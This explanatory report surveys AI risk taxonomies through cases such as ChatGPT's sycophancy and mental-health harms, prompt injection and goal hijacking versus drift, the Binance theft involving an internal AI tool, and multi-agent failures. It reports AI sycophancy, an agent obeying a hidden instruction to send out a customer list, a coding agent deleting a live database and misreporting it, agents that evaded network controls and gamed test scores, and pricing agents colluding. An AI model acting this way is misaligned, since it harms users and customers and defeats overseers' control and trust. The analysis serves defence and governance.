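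No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused any of these harms. In April 2026 a federal judge let one suit continue alongside a similar state case, but he was deciding only whether the federal court should step aside, Courthouse News reported. Incident records can make causation seem established. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025), a partly AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes ChatGPT's use as "directly linked" to several suicides, although the underlying news was about plaintiffs' claims. A researcher who treated such entries as confirmed harm would be including unproven allegations in the count.

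### What could contribute to the harm

OpenAI says it trains the model by scoring its replies with several reward signals and making high-scoring replies more likely. It says the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user who has barely slept for days plans to quit a steady job because of a sign from the universe. A careful reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.95. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total scores are:

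- careful reply: 0.9(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.9 − 0.4w
- flattering reply: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.95w = 0.6 + 0.35w

Once w exceeds 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher overall, even though the careful one still scores higher on the main signal. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first explanation, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. The user in this example might click thumbs-up immediately and regret the decision a month later, but no rating would record that regret.

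OpenAI found cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but break OpenAI's rules many messages later. The company also acknowledged that its filters had sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was.

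The states and OpenAI disagree about whether the company designed ChatGPT to make people dependent. The states cite its agreeable manner and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI wanted to keep people talking, whereas OpenAI says its goal isn't to hold people's attention. OpenAI does look at usage patterns when it tests new versions, but that is weak evidence of intent, since people also use a product more when it helps them.

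The user's own vulnerability also matters. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case relies on it, which brings back the two meanings of "user risk". An earlier illness may help explain why one person came to harm and another didn't, but it doesn't show that the chatbot's replies made no difference. The chatbot's role isn't always clear either. In Fortune (2025), Ryan McBain, a researcher at the think tank RAND, described a "gray zone" between treatment, advice and companionship. A therapist has a professional duty to notice a patient's decline, but a company selling a general assistant could argue that it never offered therapy.

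### How a small share becomes a large number

The shares below are OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of how many people show signs of a crisis in their conversations, from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The numbers of people are based on 800 million weekly users, a figure that Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, quotes from OpenAI's chief executive.

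| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. The total is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and 2.96 million, if they don't overlap at all.

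The number also grows as more people use the product. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February. If the same share of users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, that would mean 1.35 million people a week, 150,000 more than before, even if the chatbot were no more dangerous to any one user.

These estimates are very uncertain. OpenAI tolerates some false alarms so that its detection system misses fewer real cases. If the system wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 unaffected users for psychosis or mania, about 400,000 of the 560,000 in the table would be false alarms. The system will also miss people whose messages give no sign of their condition.

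Even a perfect count wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused the crises. Suppose 0.15% of people would show signs of suicidal intent in any week whether or not they used a chatbot. ChatGPT's 800 million users would then include 1.2 million such people. To find an effect, researchers would need to compare groups, for example similar people who do and don't use the chatbot, or users randomly assigned to different versions.

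The count isn't evidence that ChatGPT is harmless either. OpenAI's estimate is compatible with ChatGPT making things worse for 1% of those 1.2 million people, or 12,000 a week, while helping 2%, or 24,000 a week.

The updated GPT-5 model's replies met OpenAI's standards in 91% of a set of test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose those conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the result doesn't mean that 9% of the 1.2 million people got a bad reply.

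### The same harm in six taxonomies

Suppose a lonely user talks to a chatbot every night for months. The chatbot agrees with the user's growing delusions, its safeguards weaken, and the user ends up in hospital. An assessor could place the case as follows:

| Taxonomy | Possible category | What the assessor would examine | What the assessor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT domains | Human-computer interaction, or toxic content | The user's reliance on the chatbot, or what it wrote | The training behind the replies |
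| China's framework | Inherent (weak safety mechanisms) and derivative (emotional dependence) | The model's safeguards; effects on society | How weak safeguards and a dependent user combine |
| Three layers | Capability, human interaction and systemic impact | The replies, the user's reactions, and effects across many users | Who has to carry out each test |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Malfunctions (reliability) or systemic risks (human autonomy) | Harmful answers; evidence that people lose independence | Harm to one person from a chatbot that works as designed |
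| EU AI Act | Limited-risk system; possibly a systemic risk of the model | Whether users know it is a machine; large-scale effects on public health | Harm to one user who knows it is a machine |
| Brundage and colleagues | Emergent social phenomena | The company's claims and practices on addiction and self-harm | Companion apps from smaller companies |

The MIT team would have to choose one domain for the case. If they chose human-computer interaction, a regulator might require warnings about over-reliance, but the warnings wouldn't change a reward signal that favours flattery. The three layers don't require this choice and cover the most contributors to the harm, but a regulator couldn't use them to decide which company broke a rule.

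The EU's Code of Practice names harmful manipulation as a risk, but its definition covers large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, not one lonely user. A provider could treat the effect on many such users as a risk to public health, though it decides for itself whether that risk is systemic. The EU AI Act also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability and distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's aim or only its effect, so a regulator might not have to prove that the company meant to cause harm. It would still have to show that the chatbot exploited the vulnerability, which is harder if the chatbot is equally agreeable with everyone.

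Brundage and colleagues have the most direct category, with addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm as named examples. They also recommend comparing a company's practices with its own policies. At OpenAI in April 2025, that comparison would have shown that the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but no release test checked for it.

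### Missing category or untested category?

One reading of these events is that the risk was new and nobody had a category for it. OpenAI says that using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice was much less common a year before the update, which gives this reading some support. The safety tests that could block a release reflected an older concern, that a malicious user would try to get something harmful out of a model. That concern doesn't cover a user who sincerely asks for support and gets too much agreement.

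But researchers had described much of the problem years earlier. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* covered misplaced trust in human-like chatbots in 2021. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update, and the company had research projects on emotional reliance that weren't yet part of its release process. The second reading therefore fits sycophancy and emotional reliance better, because the categories existed but OpenAI hadn't made anyone responsible for testing for them before a release.

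OpenAI's later test results fit this reading too. They compare the GPT-5 version of August 2025 with the October update, on difficult conversations of three kinds:

| Kind of conversation | Standard safety test before October 2025? | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Yes | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | No | 50% | 97% |
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | No | 27% | 92% |

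Each percentage is the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards. The August version did best on the subject OpenAI had long tested and far worse on the other two. The longer testing may explain the gap, but the three sets may not be equally difficult, and conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly will make those models look worse.

Delusions are the strongest evidence that a category is missing. In August 2025, OpenAI gave the example of a user who feels invincible after two nights without sleep and wants to drive around the clock. It said ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could reinforce the belief by asking curious questions. A tester working from a general category such as over-reliance would be unlikely to try that conversation, because the user already holds the false belief and it doesn't depend on trusting the chatbot.

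Suicide differs from the other cases because OpenAI had both a category and a test for it. OpenAI acknowledged a weakness in long conversations, which a test of short exchanges wouldn't find. Adding a category wouldn't have helped, and neither would putting someone in charge of the existing test unless that person had the authority to change it.

### What developers and lawmakers have added

After the April update, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. It estimated that the updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in these areas.

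OpenAI wrote those standards with help from more than 170 clinicians. The clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If they had judged half the replies acceptable, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.42 to 0.54. The measured improvement therefore depends partly on whose judgment counts as correct.

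OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes safeguards for risks that emerge slowly. A separate model now writes short "safety summaries" of worrying earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can use if a later request seems dangerous. Memory can make sycophancy worse, but here it also serves as a safeguard. Safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, and a rise from 20% to 30% would be far less reassuring than one from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors, and an error could lead ChatGPT to treat a healthy person as a danger to themselves.

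The company has also changed the product around the model. It introduced parental controls in September 2025 and later announced a feature that lets adults name someone to notify if they may need support. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes a teen version with stronger safeguards that OpenAI launched in August 2026. These measures are most helpful to users who are young or have someone to name, so they may do little for isolated adults.

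Lawmakers have focused mostly on chatbots that act like companions. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026 and requires operators of these chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. China's rules on services that imitate human interaction followed in July. Such laws give specific companies specific duties, which a taxonomy can't do, but they raise the question of when a general assistant becomes a companion, since a person may use the same chatbot for tax forms and for comfort.

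The eight states want courts to go further, with penalties, damages and orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI is aligned with human values. That restriction addresses loss of control and would do little for someone whose chatbot agrees with everything they say.

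## Hijacked and drifting AI agents: where system risk meets user risk

A chatbot can do harm through words, for example by encouraging a delusion. An AI agent can also send emails, change files and spend money, so if its goal changes partway through a task, it may do damage before anyone reads its output. Security researchers call this change hijacking when it comes from outside, for example from a document the agent reads, and drift when investigators can find no outside cause.

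### When reading material becomes an order

The Korean lawyer 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, gives the example of an AI assistant that summarises a business partner's document. The document contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address, and the assistant treats it as part of the task. The user asked only for a summary and never saw the instruction.

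This can happen because a language model receives the user's request, the product's standing instructions and the partner's document as one sequence of text. Developers train models to give the user's request priority over anything in a document, but the training isn't fully reliable. Aikido, a security company, describes natural language as an input that can carry instructions. A word-counting program, by contrast, would only count the words in the hidden sentence.

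There are at least four reasonable descriptions of this prompt injection:

| Description | What went wrong | Who could prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model flaw | The model obeyed text it should have summarised | The model's developer |
| System design flaw | A tool for writing summaries could send the customer list anywhere | The company that built the product |
| Misuse by an outsider | Someone planted the sentence | The partner, if a stranger tampered with its document; the police |
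| User's mistake | The user connected the customer database to save time | The user, or the employer |

All four can be true at once, and the list would have stayed private if any one of them had been false. But the four remedies aren't equally dependable. Developers can make models resist more of these orders but can't promise they will resist all of them, and the outsider may be in another country. A written instruction to ignore outside orders isn't enough, so the recommended remedy is to restrict, in the software itself, what the assistant can read and where it can send things, because those limits still work when the model obeys the wrong text.

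Blaming the user is the least fair description, because people have to give agents access to make them useful, and this user couldn't see the hidden sentence. "User risk" would also be a confusing label, since the user helped cause the leak but the customers on the list suffer from it. 이 argues that under Korean data protection law, a company can't escape responsibility by pointing out that it used a famous company's AI. A breach doesn't automatically make the company liable. In a dispute, liability would depend on whether the company's protections matched the risk and whether excessive permissions made the damage worse.

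### How Cisco separates hijacking from drift

Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, published its first AI risk taxonomy in December 2025. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) covers threats including harmful output, poisoned data and the misuse of agents and tools. The taxonomy sorts threats by the attacker's objective and technique, according to Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* page. This sorting doesn't suit cases where an agent deletes a database when nobody is attacking it.

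The second version, which Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* introduced nine months later, therefore has a new category called "agentic autonomy failures". It covers three kinds of behaviour:

- **Excessive agency:** the agent goes beyond its authority, for example by skipping an approval or using a tool the task doesn't call for.
- **Goal drift:** the agent adds unauthorised work, replaces its goal with another, or gradually stops observing its limits during a long session.
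- **Reward hacking:** the agent produces the appearance of success, for example by gaming the measure that people use to judge its work.

Cisco's taxonomy classifies a change in an agent's goal as goal hijacking if a user, an attacker, a tool's response or a poisoned document introduced the new goal. It classifies the change as goal drift only if nobody can identify an outside instruction that caused it.

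Version 1 of Cisco's taxonomy had separate categories for prompt injection and for jailbreaks, in which someone words a request so that a model breaks its own rules. Version 2 puts both under goal hijacking. Cisco explains that five researchers classifying the hardest attacks would probably disagree, and that automated detectors become less reliable when forced to separate such similar categories. The lower levels of the taxonomy still record where the input came from, but anyone who counts only the top-level categories will group a user who deliberately jailbreaks an agent with a user who is the victim of an agent that obeys a stranger's document.

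Cisco also classifies two real incidents. In July 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything, then wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible. Cisco calls this excessive agency, since there was no attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that agents running with reduced safeguards had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, got around network controls and broken into part of Hugging Face's systems. Reviewers found that many agents recognised this was outside their task but kept looking for ways to influence their test score. Cisco classifies the case as reward hacking combined with excessive agency.

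Detailed written rules settle borderline cases based on everything an agent did during a task, so a brief deviation that the agent corrects itself can be treated differently from one that a user had to stop. If people fully restore a deleted database, Cisco may remove the label for the harmful outcome, but the violation stays in the audit record. This separation is useful because a company that had a backup still needs to know that its agent ignored an order.

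Cisco wants an advanced AI model to apply these rules because, it argues, no human can keep such long definitions in mind. A model may well be more consistent. But the record of a hijacked agent contains the planted instruction, which could also hijack the model that reads the record to classify the case.

Cisco sells AI Defense, a product meant to protect companies' AI agents (McCann, 2026, *AI Defense*), and the first version of the taxonomy appears on a page with the same name. The distinction between hijacking and drift is sensible regardless of who sells the product, but Cisco gains commercially if customers conclude that agents need more supervision.

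### Why the source of the new aim matters

Hijacking and drift need partly different defences. Screening documents for planted instructions can't stop drift, because there are none to find. To guard against drift, a company needs a task description and stopping conditions that the agent can't change, and an independent check of the result. Narrow permissions and human approval for important actions limit the damage in both cases, so a company that doesn't know which problem it has can start with those.

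The distinction also determines whom to warn. If an attacker planted the instruction, other companies may have received the same document and should be warned. If the agent drifted, the cause may be a model that thousands of other companies use, so its developer needs to know.

Cisco's definition counts a case as drift when investigators find no outside text that caused it, so the label's accuracy depends on the logs. Suppose that 100 agents go off course, 60 because of outside text and 40 without it. If the logs preserve the text in 70% of the hijackings, investigators will find 42 of them. They will record the other 58 cases as drift, including 18 that were hijackings. A company with worse logs would seem to have fewer attackers and less reliable agents, even if its agents were identical.

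The companies involved may also prefer different explanations. A model's developer would prefer that an outsider hijacked the agent, while a company that let the agent read outsiders' documents would prefer that the model drifted. If the logs don't show which happened, the accurate label is "unknown". Investigators can still record that the agent exceeded its authority, because its actions are enough to show that.

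If they have kept the suspicious document, they can also rerun the task with and without it. An agent that goes off course in 15 of 20 runs with the document and in none without it was very probably hijacked. To make this possible, Cisco recommends keeping a complete record of messages, tool use and resulting changes. 이 adds that the record should show who approved important actions, and that contracts with AI suppliers should say which records they must hand over after an incident. These records can also contain personal data and business secrets, so companies need rules about what to keep and for how long.

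### OWASP's boundaries

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security problems, has a separate list for AI agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) reported its release in December 2025. The online guide *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* explains that the list covers systems that plan, make decisions and delegate tasks, while OWASP's earlier list for language models focuses on the risks of interacting with a model.

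"Agent goal hijack" is listed first, and Kratikal, a security company, says the list runs from most to least critical. Kratikal describes the hijack as an attacker manipulating the agent into changing its objective or carrying out hidden instructions. Cisco's definition requires only an outside source, which need not be an attacker.

The closest category to drift is the last one, "rogue agents". Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises it as "compromised or malicious" agents that deviate from their goals, collude, copy themselves or take over workflows. An outsider may have compromised such an agent, so the category can include cases that Cisco would call hijacking. It less clearly includes an agent that games a test score, since nobody has compromised that agent and few people would call it malicious.

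| Case | Cisco | OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger hides an order in a document | Goal hijacking | Agent goal hijack |
| A harmless tool response happens to redirect the agent | Goal hijacking | Unclear, because there is no attacker |
| The agent replaces its goal and no outside cause is on record | Goal drift | Rogue agents, if "malicious" is read broadly |
| The agent uses a tool it wasn't supposed to use | Excessive agency | Probably tool misuse, or identity and privilege abuse |

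OWASP's categories also overlap, by design or at least in practice. Straiker, which sells security for agents, describes a goal hijack that leads to tool misuse and then to cascading failures, which people miss because they trust the agent's confident output. This sequence fits four of the ten categories. OWASP's main principle is "least agency", which according to Aikido means giving agents only as much autonomy as they need for safe, limited tasks. This helps against both hijacking and drift, so it applies whatever the cause.

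### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it. Binance investigated and found that one of its internal AI tools had played a part, which makes the theft a good test of these categories.

The attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a tampered installer for an AI coding tool, according to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026). Binance noticed the breach and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on its wallets, the systems that store and trade cryptocurrency. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the attackers then approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews,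 including a video call with a supposed chief executive, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that on 20 October the attackers used his computer "plus an internal AI tool" to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they began the theft with stolen credentials. They moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Binance says that about $2.85 billion has been frozen or intercepted and that it will repay its customers.

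Binance hasn't disclosed how the attackers exploited the tool, according to the AI Incident Database's *Cryptocurrency exchanges* page. The attackers may have planted instructions for it, given it orders through the engineer's account, or replaced it with a malicious version. Only planted instructions would clearly be a goal hijack. The attackers removed traces of their first break-in, so Binance may not know every step. It has hired a security company to check its findings.

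| Category | Would it record the theft? |
|---|---|
| Malicious use (*International AI Safety Report*) | Yes, as a cyberattack |
| Malfunctions (same report) | Only if the tool failed, and not if it obeyed what looked like a valid order |
| Financial losses (La Malfa and colleagues) | Yes, but without the route the attackers took |
| Goal hijacking (Cisco and OWASP) | Only if the attackers redirected the tool |
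| Identity and privilege abuse (OWASP) | Probably, if the tool acted with an engineer's permissions |
| Agentic autonomy failures (Cisco) | No, because people directed the theft |

None of these categories alone indicates that the AI belonged to the victim. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks that was the only new thing about the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says "None of it required a model" about the other steps, which included a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission.

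This fits what Binance has published, but it doesn't show that the attackers used no AI of their own. People can use AI for work that doesn't require it, and Segal, writing before Binance released its findings, thought the attackers probably had. Segal also calls the theft the first large incident to raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI. The word "large" matters because the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists an earlier case, in which someone exploited an AI workflow at the software project Cline to publish an unauthorised package.

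It is also unclear how much the tool contributed. If the attackers could have reached the two developers' computers without it, counting $6.3 billion as AI-related harm would greatly exaggerate the AI's role. If the tool gave them access they couldn't have obtained otherwise, its permissions were a serious system risk, and a label such as "cyberattack" would hide this.

The AI Incident Database has a similar gap. It lists Binance only as a harmed party and names North Korea's government and "hackers" among the deployers, although Binance was the deployer in the usual sense of the word. Anyone searching the database for companies that had deployed a vulnerable AI tool would miss the largest case. The database can give one organisation several roles, and it lists OpenAI as developer, deployer and harmed party in the Hugging Face break-in.

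Segal, whose company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, points out another reason records may be incomplete. An employee who ran a suspicious file during a job interview must admit to job hunting to report it. He has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but he recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish such reports. Calling the download a "user mistake" and disciplining the employee would make the next report less likely.

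### Failures that need more than one agent

Some failures have no attacker and no drifting agent. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures that arise among several agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate:

| Failure | Agents' goals | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | They fail to cooperate |
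| Conflict | Different | They fail to cooperate |
| Collusion | Usually competing | They cooperate when people don't want them to |

Agents that each work perfectly on their own can still fail to coordinate. Suppose one company's delivery robots always keep left in a corridor and another's always keep right. Each company tests its robots only with one another, and they always pass without trouble. But when a robot from one company meets a robot from the other, they block each other. Neither company's tests could find this problem, because it occurs only when the two kinds of robot meet.

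Conflict could arise if two hospitals used agents to buy the same scarce medicine. Each agent might order extra in case the other did, and smaller hospitals would run out, even though both agents did what their owners wanted. Hammond and colleagues conclude that aligning each agent with its owner can't prevent conflict when the owners' interests differ.

An agent that would collude with other agents can look competitive when tested alone. Suppose two shops' agents set the price of a product that costs €6 to supply, and 100 customers a day buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. If both charge €10, each shop earns 50 × €4 = €200 a day. A tester then pits one agent against a rival that always charges €10. Cutting the price to €9 wins every customer and earns 100 × €3 = €300 a day, so an agent built to maximise long-term profit will cut its price, and the tester will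 see healthy competition.

If the rival is another agent that matches any cut the next day, the same cut earns €300 once and then 50 × €3 = €150 a day. After the first few days, that is worse than leaving the price alone, so both agents can stay at €10. Customers pay more, although nobody told either agent to collude and neither has changed its goal.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that can lead to these failures, such as private information, feedback loops and the way errors spread through a network. Tests of single agents can predict a little of this. If 20 agents work in sequence and each is right 99% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. But that calculation assumes independent errors, and 20 copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

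In the Hugging Face break-in, agents worked together in a way nobody wanted, which resembles collusion, although the agents weren't competitors. Cisco's labels for it, reward hacking and excessive agency, describe what the agents did but not that they did it together. OWASP has categories for insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, and rogue agents, which may collude. The two pricing agents would still be hard to classify, since they aren't rogue and don't need to communicate.

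Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents with a variety of other agents, running open-ended simulations, and checking how well the results match real use. With 100 different agents, there are already 4,950 possible pairs, so testers can't try every combination. A company can test its own agents together before releasing them, but it usually can't include its competitors' agents, which are the ones its pricing agent will interact with.

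## Tracing how harm happens across categories

Two delivery robots can block each other because one keeps left and the other keeps right. Neither is faulty, so a taxonomy that classifies harms by which part failed has no category for the problem. The main alternative to classifying a harm is to describe the chain of events that leads to it.

Safety engineers have long traced how harm happens across categories. In the early 2000s, the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed treating safety as a property of the whole system, including the people in it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) grew out of that idea, and the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects.

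A loss can occur even when every component of a system works properly. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a spacecraft that crashes while landing. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, which produces a touchdown signal while the craft is still in the air, so the computer switches off the thruster, as it should after a landing. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI.

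### From a loss back to its causes

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA's four steps to AI. The bank chatbot that quoted last year's fee can show how they work.

Analysts first list the losses, meaning the things people don't want to lose. For the bank, these could be customers' money and its own reputation. They also draw a boundary around what the bank can control, which includes its documents but not a rival bank's lower fee. They look for hazards within that boundary, such as the chatbot being able to find fees that no longer apply.

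Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. It acts on something below it and receives feedback about the result. Suppose the bank's pricing team sets the fees, its web team maintains the documents, the chatbot uses the documents to advise customers, and customers decide whether to send money. The diagram might show that complaints about fees go to the payments department and never reach the web team.

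The third step is to ask how each action could be unsafe. STPA has four standard possibilities, shown here for the web team's job of replacing the old fee table:

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody does it | The old table stays in place |
| Someone does it wrongly | The team deletes the new table and keeps the old one |
| It happens too early, too late or in the wrong order | The team replaces the table a week after the fee changes |
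| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The team removes one copy and stops looking for others |

Finally, analysts work out why each of these might happen. The web team may not know that the chatbot searches that folder, or the pricing team may not have told them about the new fee. These explanations are called loss scenarios, and each suggests a safeguard. If nobody told the web team, the bank could prevent a new fee from taking effect until someone confirms that the old table is gone. With only a label such as "system risk, outdated data", analysts could find the right folder but wouldn't learn that nobody had told the web team about the fee.

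### A sepsis alert that doctors could misread

Rismani and colleagues tried the method on three AI systems. One, under development in the Netherlands, predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before doctors suspect it. The model raises an alert and a doctor decides what to do.

The analysis identified misdiagnosis as a hazard that could lead to a baby's death. A doctor could make a misdiagnosis by trusting a wrong alert too much or by misunderstanding an alert. Rismani and colleagues point out that an audit of the model alone could find acceptable accuracy and fairness and still miss this hazard.

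They also found that the doctor's role depends on hospital policy. The same model is a source of information if doctors are allowed to ignore its alert, but it in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to follow it.

Once analysts have a scenario, they can trace it back through the diagram. A misdiagnosis might start with a gap in the training data that the data team never mentioned to the model's developers, with a weakness in the model, or with a doctor who doesn't understand the alert. The diagram can also show cases where it takes two of these together to cause the misdiagnosis.

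This argument is convincing, but Rismani and colleagues didn't compare the results of a team using STPA with those of a team using a taxonomy as a checklist. For the sepsis system, the lead author relied mainly on a published paper and a meeting with the developers. Over-reliance is also a familiar category in AI risk taxonomies, so a good checklist would have included it. The analysis added who might rely on which alert, and under what hospital policy.

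*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to AI that helps doctors diagnose disease. Its five hazards include doctors relying on the system too much and doctors rejecting its advice because it comes from an algorithm. A warning that reduces over-reliance could easily make doctors reject more advice, so a hospital should consider both hazards before adding a warning. The analysis leaves out poor data and errors by the algorithm, so it can't show how doctors' trust combines with the system's error rate.

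### How a safer chatbot can lose most of its gain

Suppose the bank's chatbot gives 100,000 answers about fees and 2% of them are wrong. Customers trust half of the wrong answers without checking, and a tenth of those they trust lead to a financial loss. The number of losses is

100,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 100.

The bank then improves its search function and halves the error rate, which would halve the losses if customers checked answers as often as before. But customers notice that the chatbot is usually right, and they begin to trust 80% of its wrong answers without checking.

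| | Before | Half the errors, same checking | Half the errors, less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers that customers trust | 1,000 | 500 | 800 |
| Losses | 100 | 50 | 80 |

The bank expected to prevent 50 losses and prevented only 20. If customers had stopped checking altogether, losses would have returned to 100.

The error rate falls under reliability, unchecked trust under over-reliance, and the lost money under financial harm. Someone testing reliability would report that errors had halved. Someone studying over-reliance would see that trust had risen, but couldn't tell how much harm this did without knowing the error rate, since trusting a chatbot that is never wrong does no harm. Someone counting financial harm would report that losses had fallen from 100 to 80. All three would be correct, but none would report that the bank had expected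 to prevent 30 more losses than it did.

Describing the chain also makes it easier to see where else the bank could act. If it showed the real fee on the confirmation screen, and this halved the share of trusted wrong answers that cause a loss, there would be 40 losses even with 80% trust, without the bank having to persuade anyone to be more careful.

These numbers are invented, and real customers might check less or not change their behaviour at all. The bank could find out by measuring how often customers open the official price list before and after the improvement.

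### Pathways to catastrophe

Chin uses chains of events for much larger harms. The paper rates six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions and maps each risk's pathway from a hazard through an event to a consequence. The dimensions record the number of agents, the shape of the causal chain, whether the harm is intentional, whether the AI succeeds or fails at its task, whether humans or AI cause the harm, whether it reaches people outside the activity, and whether it is direct or indirect.

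| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | A model that can help make such weapons | Someone releases a dangerous agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyber offence | A model that can carry out cyberattacks | An attack | Damage to critical infrastructure |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI builds weapons and drones | Human extinction |
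| Gradual loss of control | AI that is good at many tasks | AI displaces human labour | People lose their autonomy |
| Environmental | Data centres that use a lot of energy | Greater use of fossil fuels | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical | Tension between countries racing to develop AI | Almost any trigger | War |

The pathways are more informative than the ratings. Weapons and cyber offence have the same rating on six of the seven dimensions, but their pathways differ. Someone who wants to use a biological weapon must first produce it, which gives governments a chance to intervene that they don't have with an attack carried out entirely online. The pathways also show where prevention is difficult. A developer can limit a model's knowledge of weapons, but few people would want to stop AI from being good at ordinary work, so Chin expects most measures against gradual loss of control to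 come later in the pathway, such as making sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs.

The ratings depend heavily on judgment, as Chin acknowledges. In discussing gradual loss of control, Chin leaves open whether the AI succeeds or fails and whether the effect is direct or indirect, but the paper's summary gives a definite answer to both. Chin also rates weapons risks as mostly affecting people directly involved in the activity, which seems wrong for an engineered pandemic. Each pathway shows only one possible scenario, and Chin doesn't estimate how likely or severe any of them is.

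### Adding probabilities

Catastrophes that haven't happened can't be counted the way a bank can count an AI system's wrong answers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risk of such catastrophes. They concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and some kinds of loss of control, but several of the problems they describe also apply to the bank.

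Most current risk models treat their factors as independent. A model of the chatbot built this way would have predicted 50 losses, because it would have kept trust at 50% when the error rate fell. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Including such connections quickly becomes laborious, since *n* factors have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for five factors and 45 for ten. There is also rarely enough data to estimate how each pair is related.

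Most models also describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. The bank could have a similar feedback loop, because customers who check less will report fewer wrong answers, so the web team will find fewer old documents and the error rate may rise again. Standard Bayesian networks, which diagram how the probability of one event depends on others, can represent the link between errors and trust but can't directly represent such a loop.

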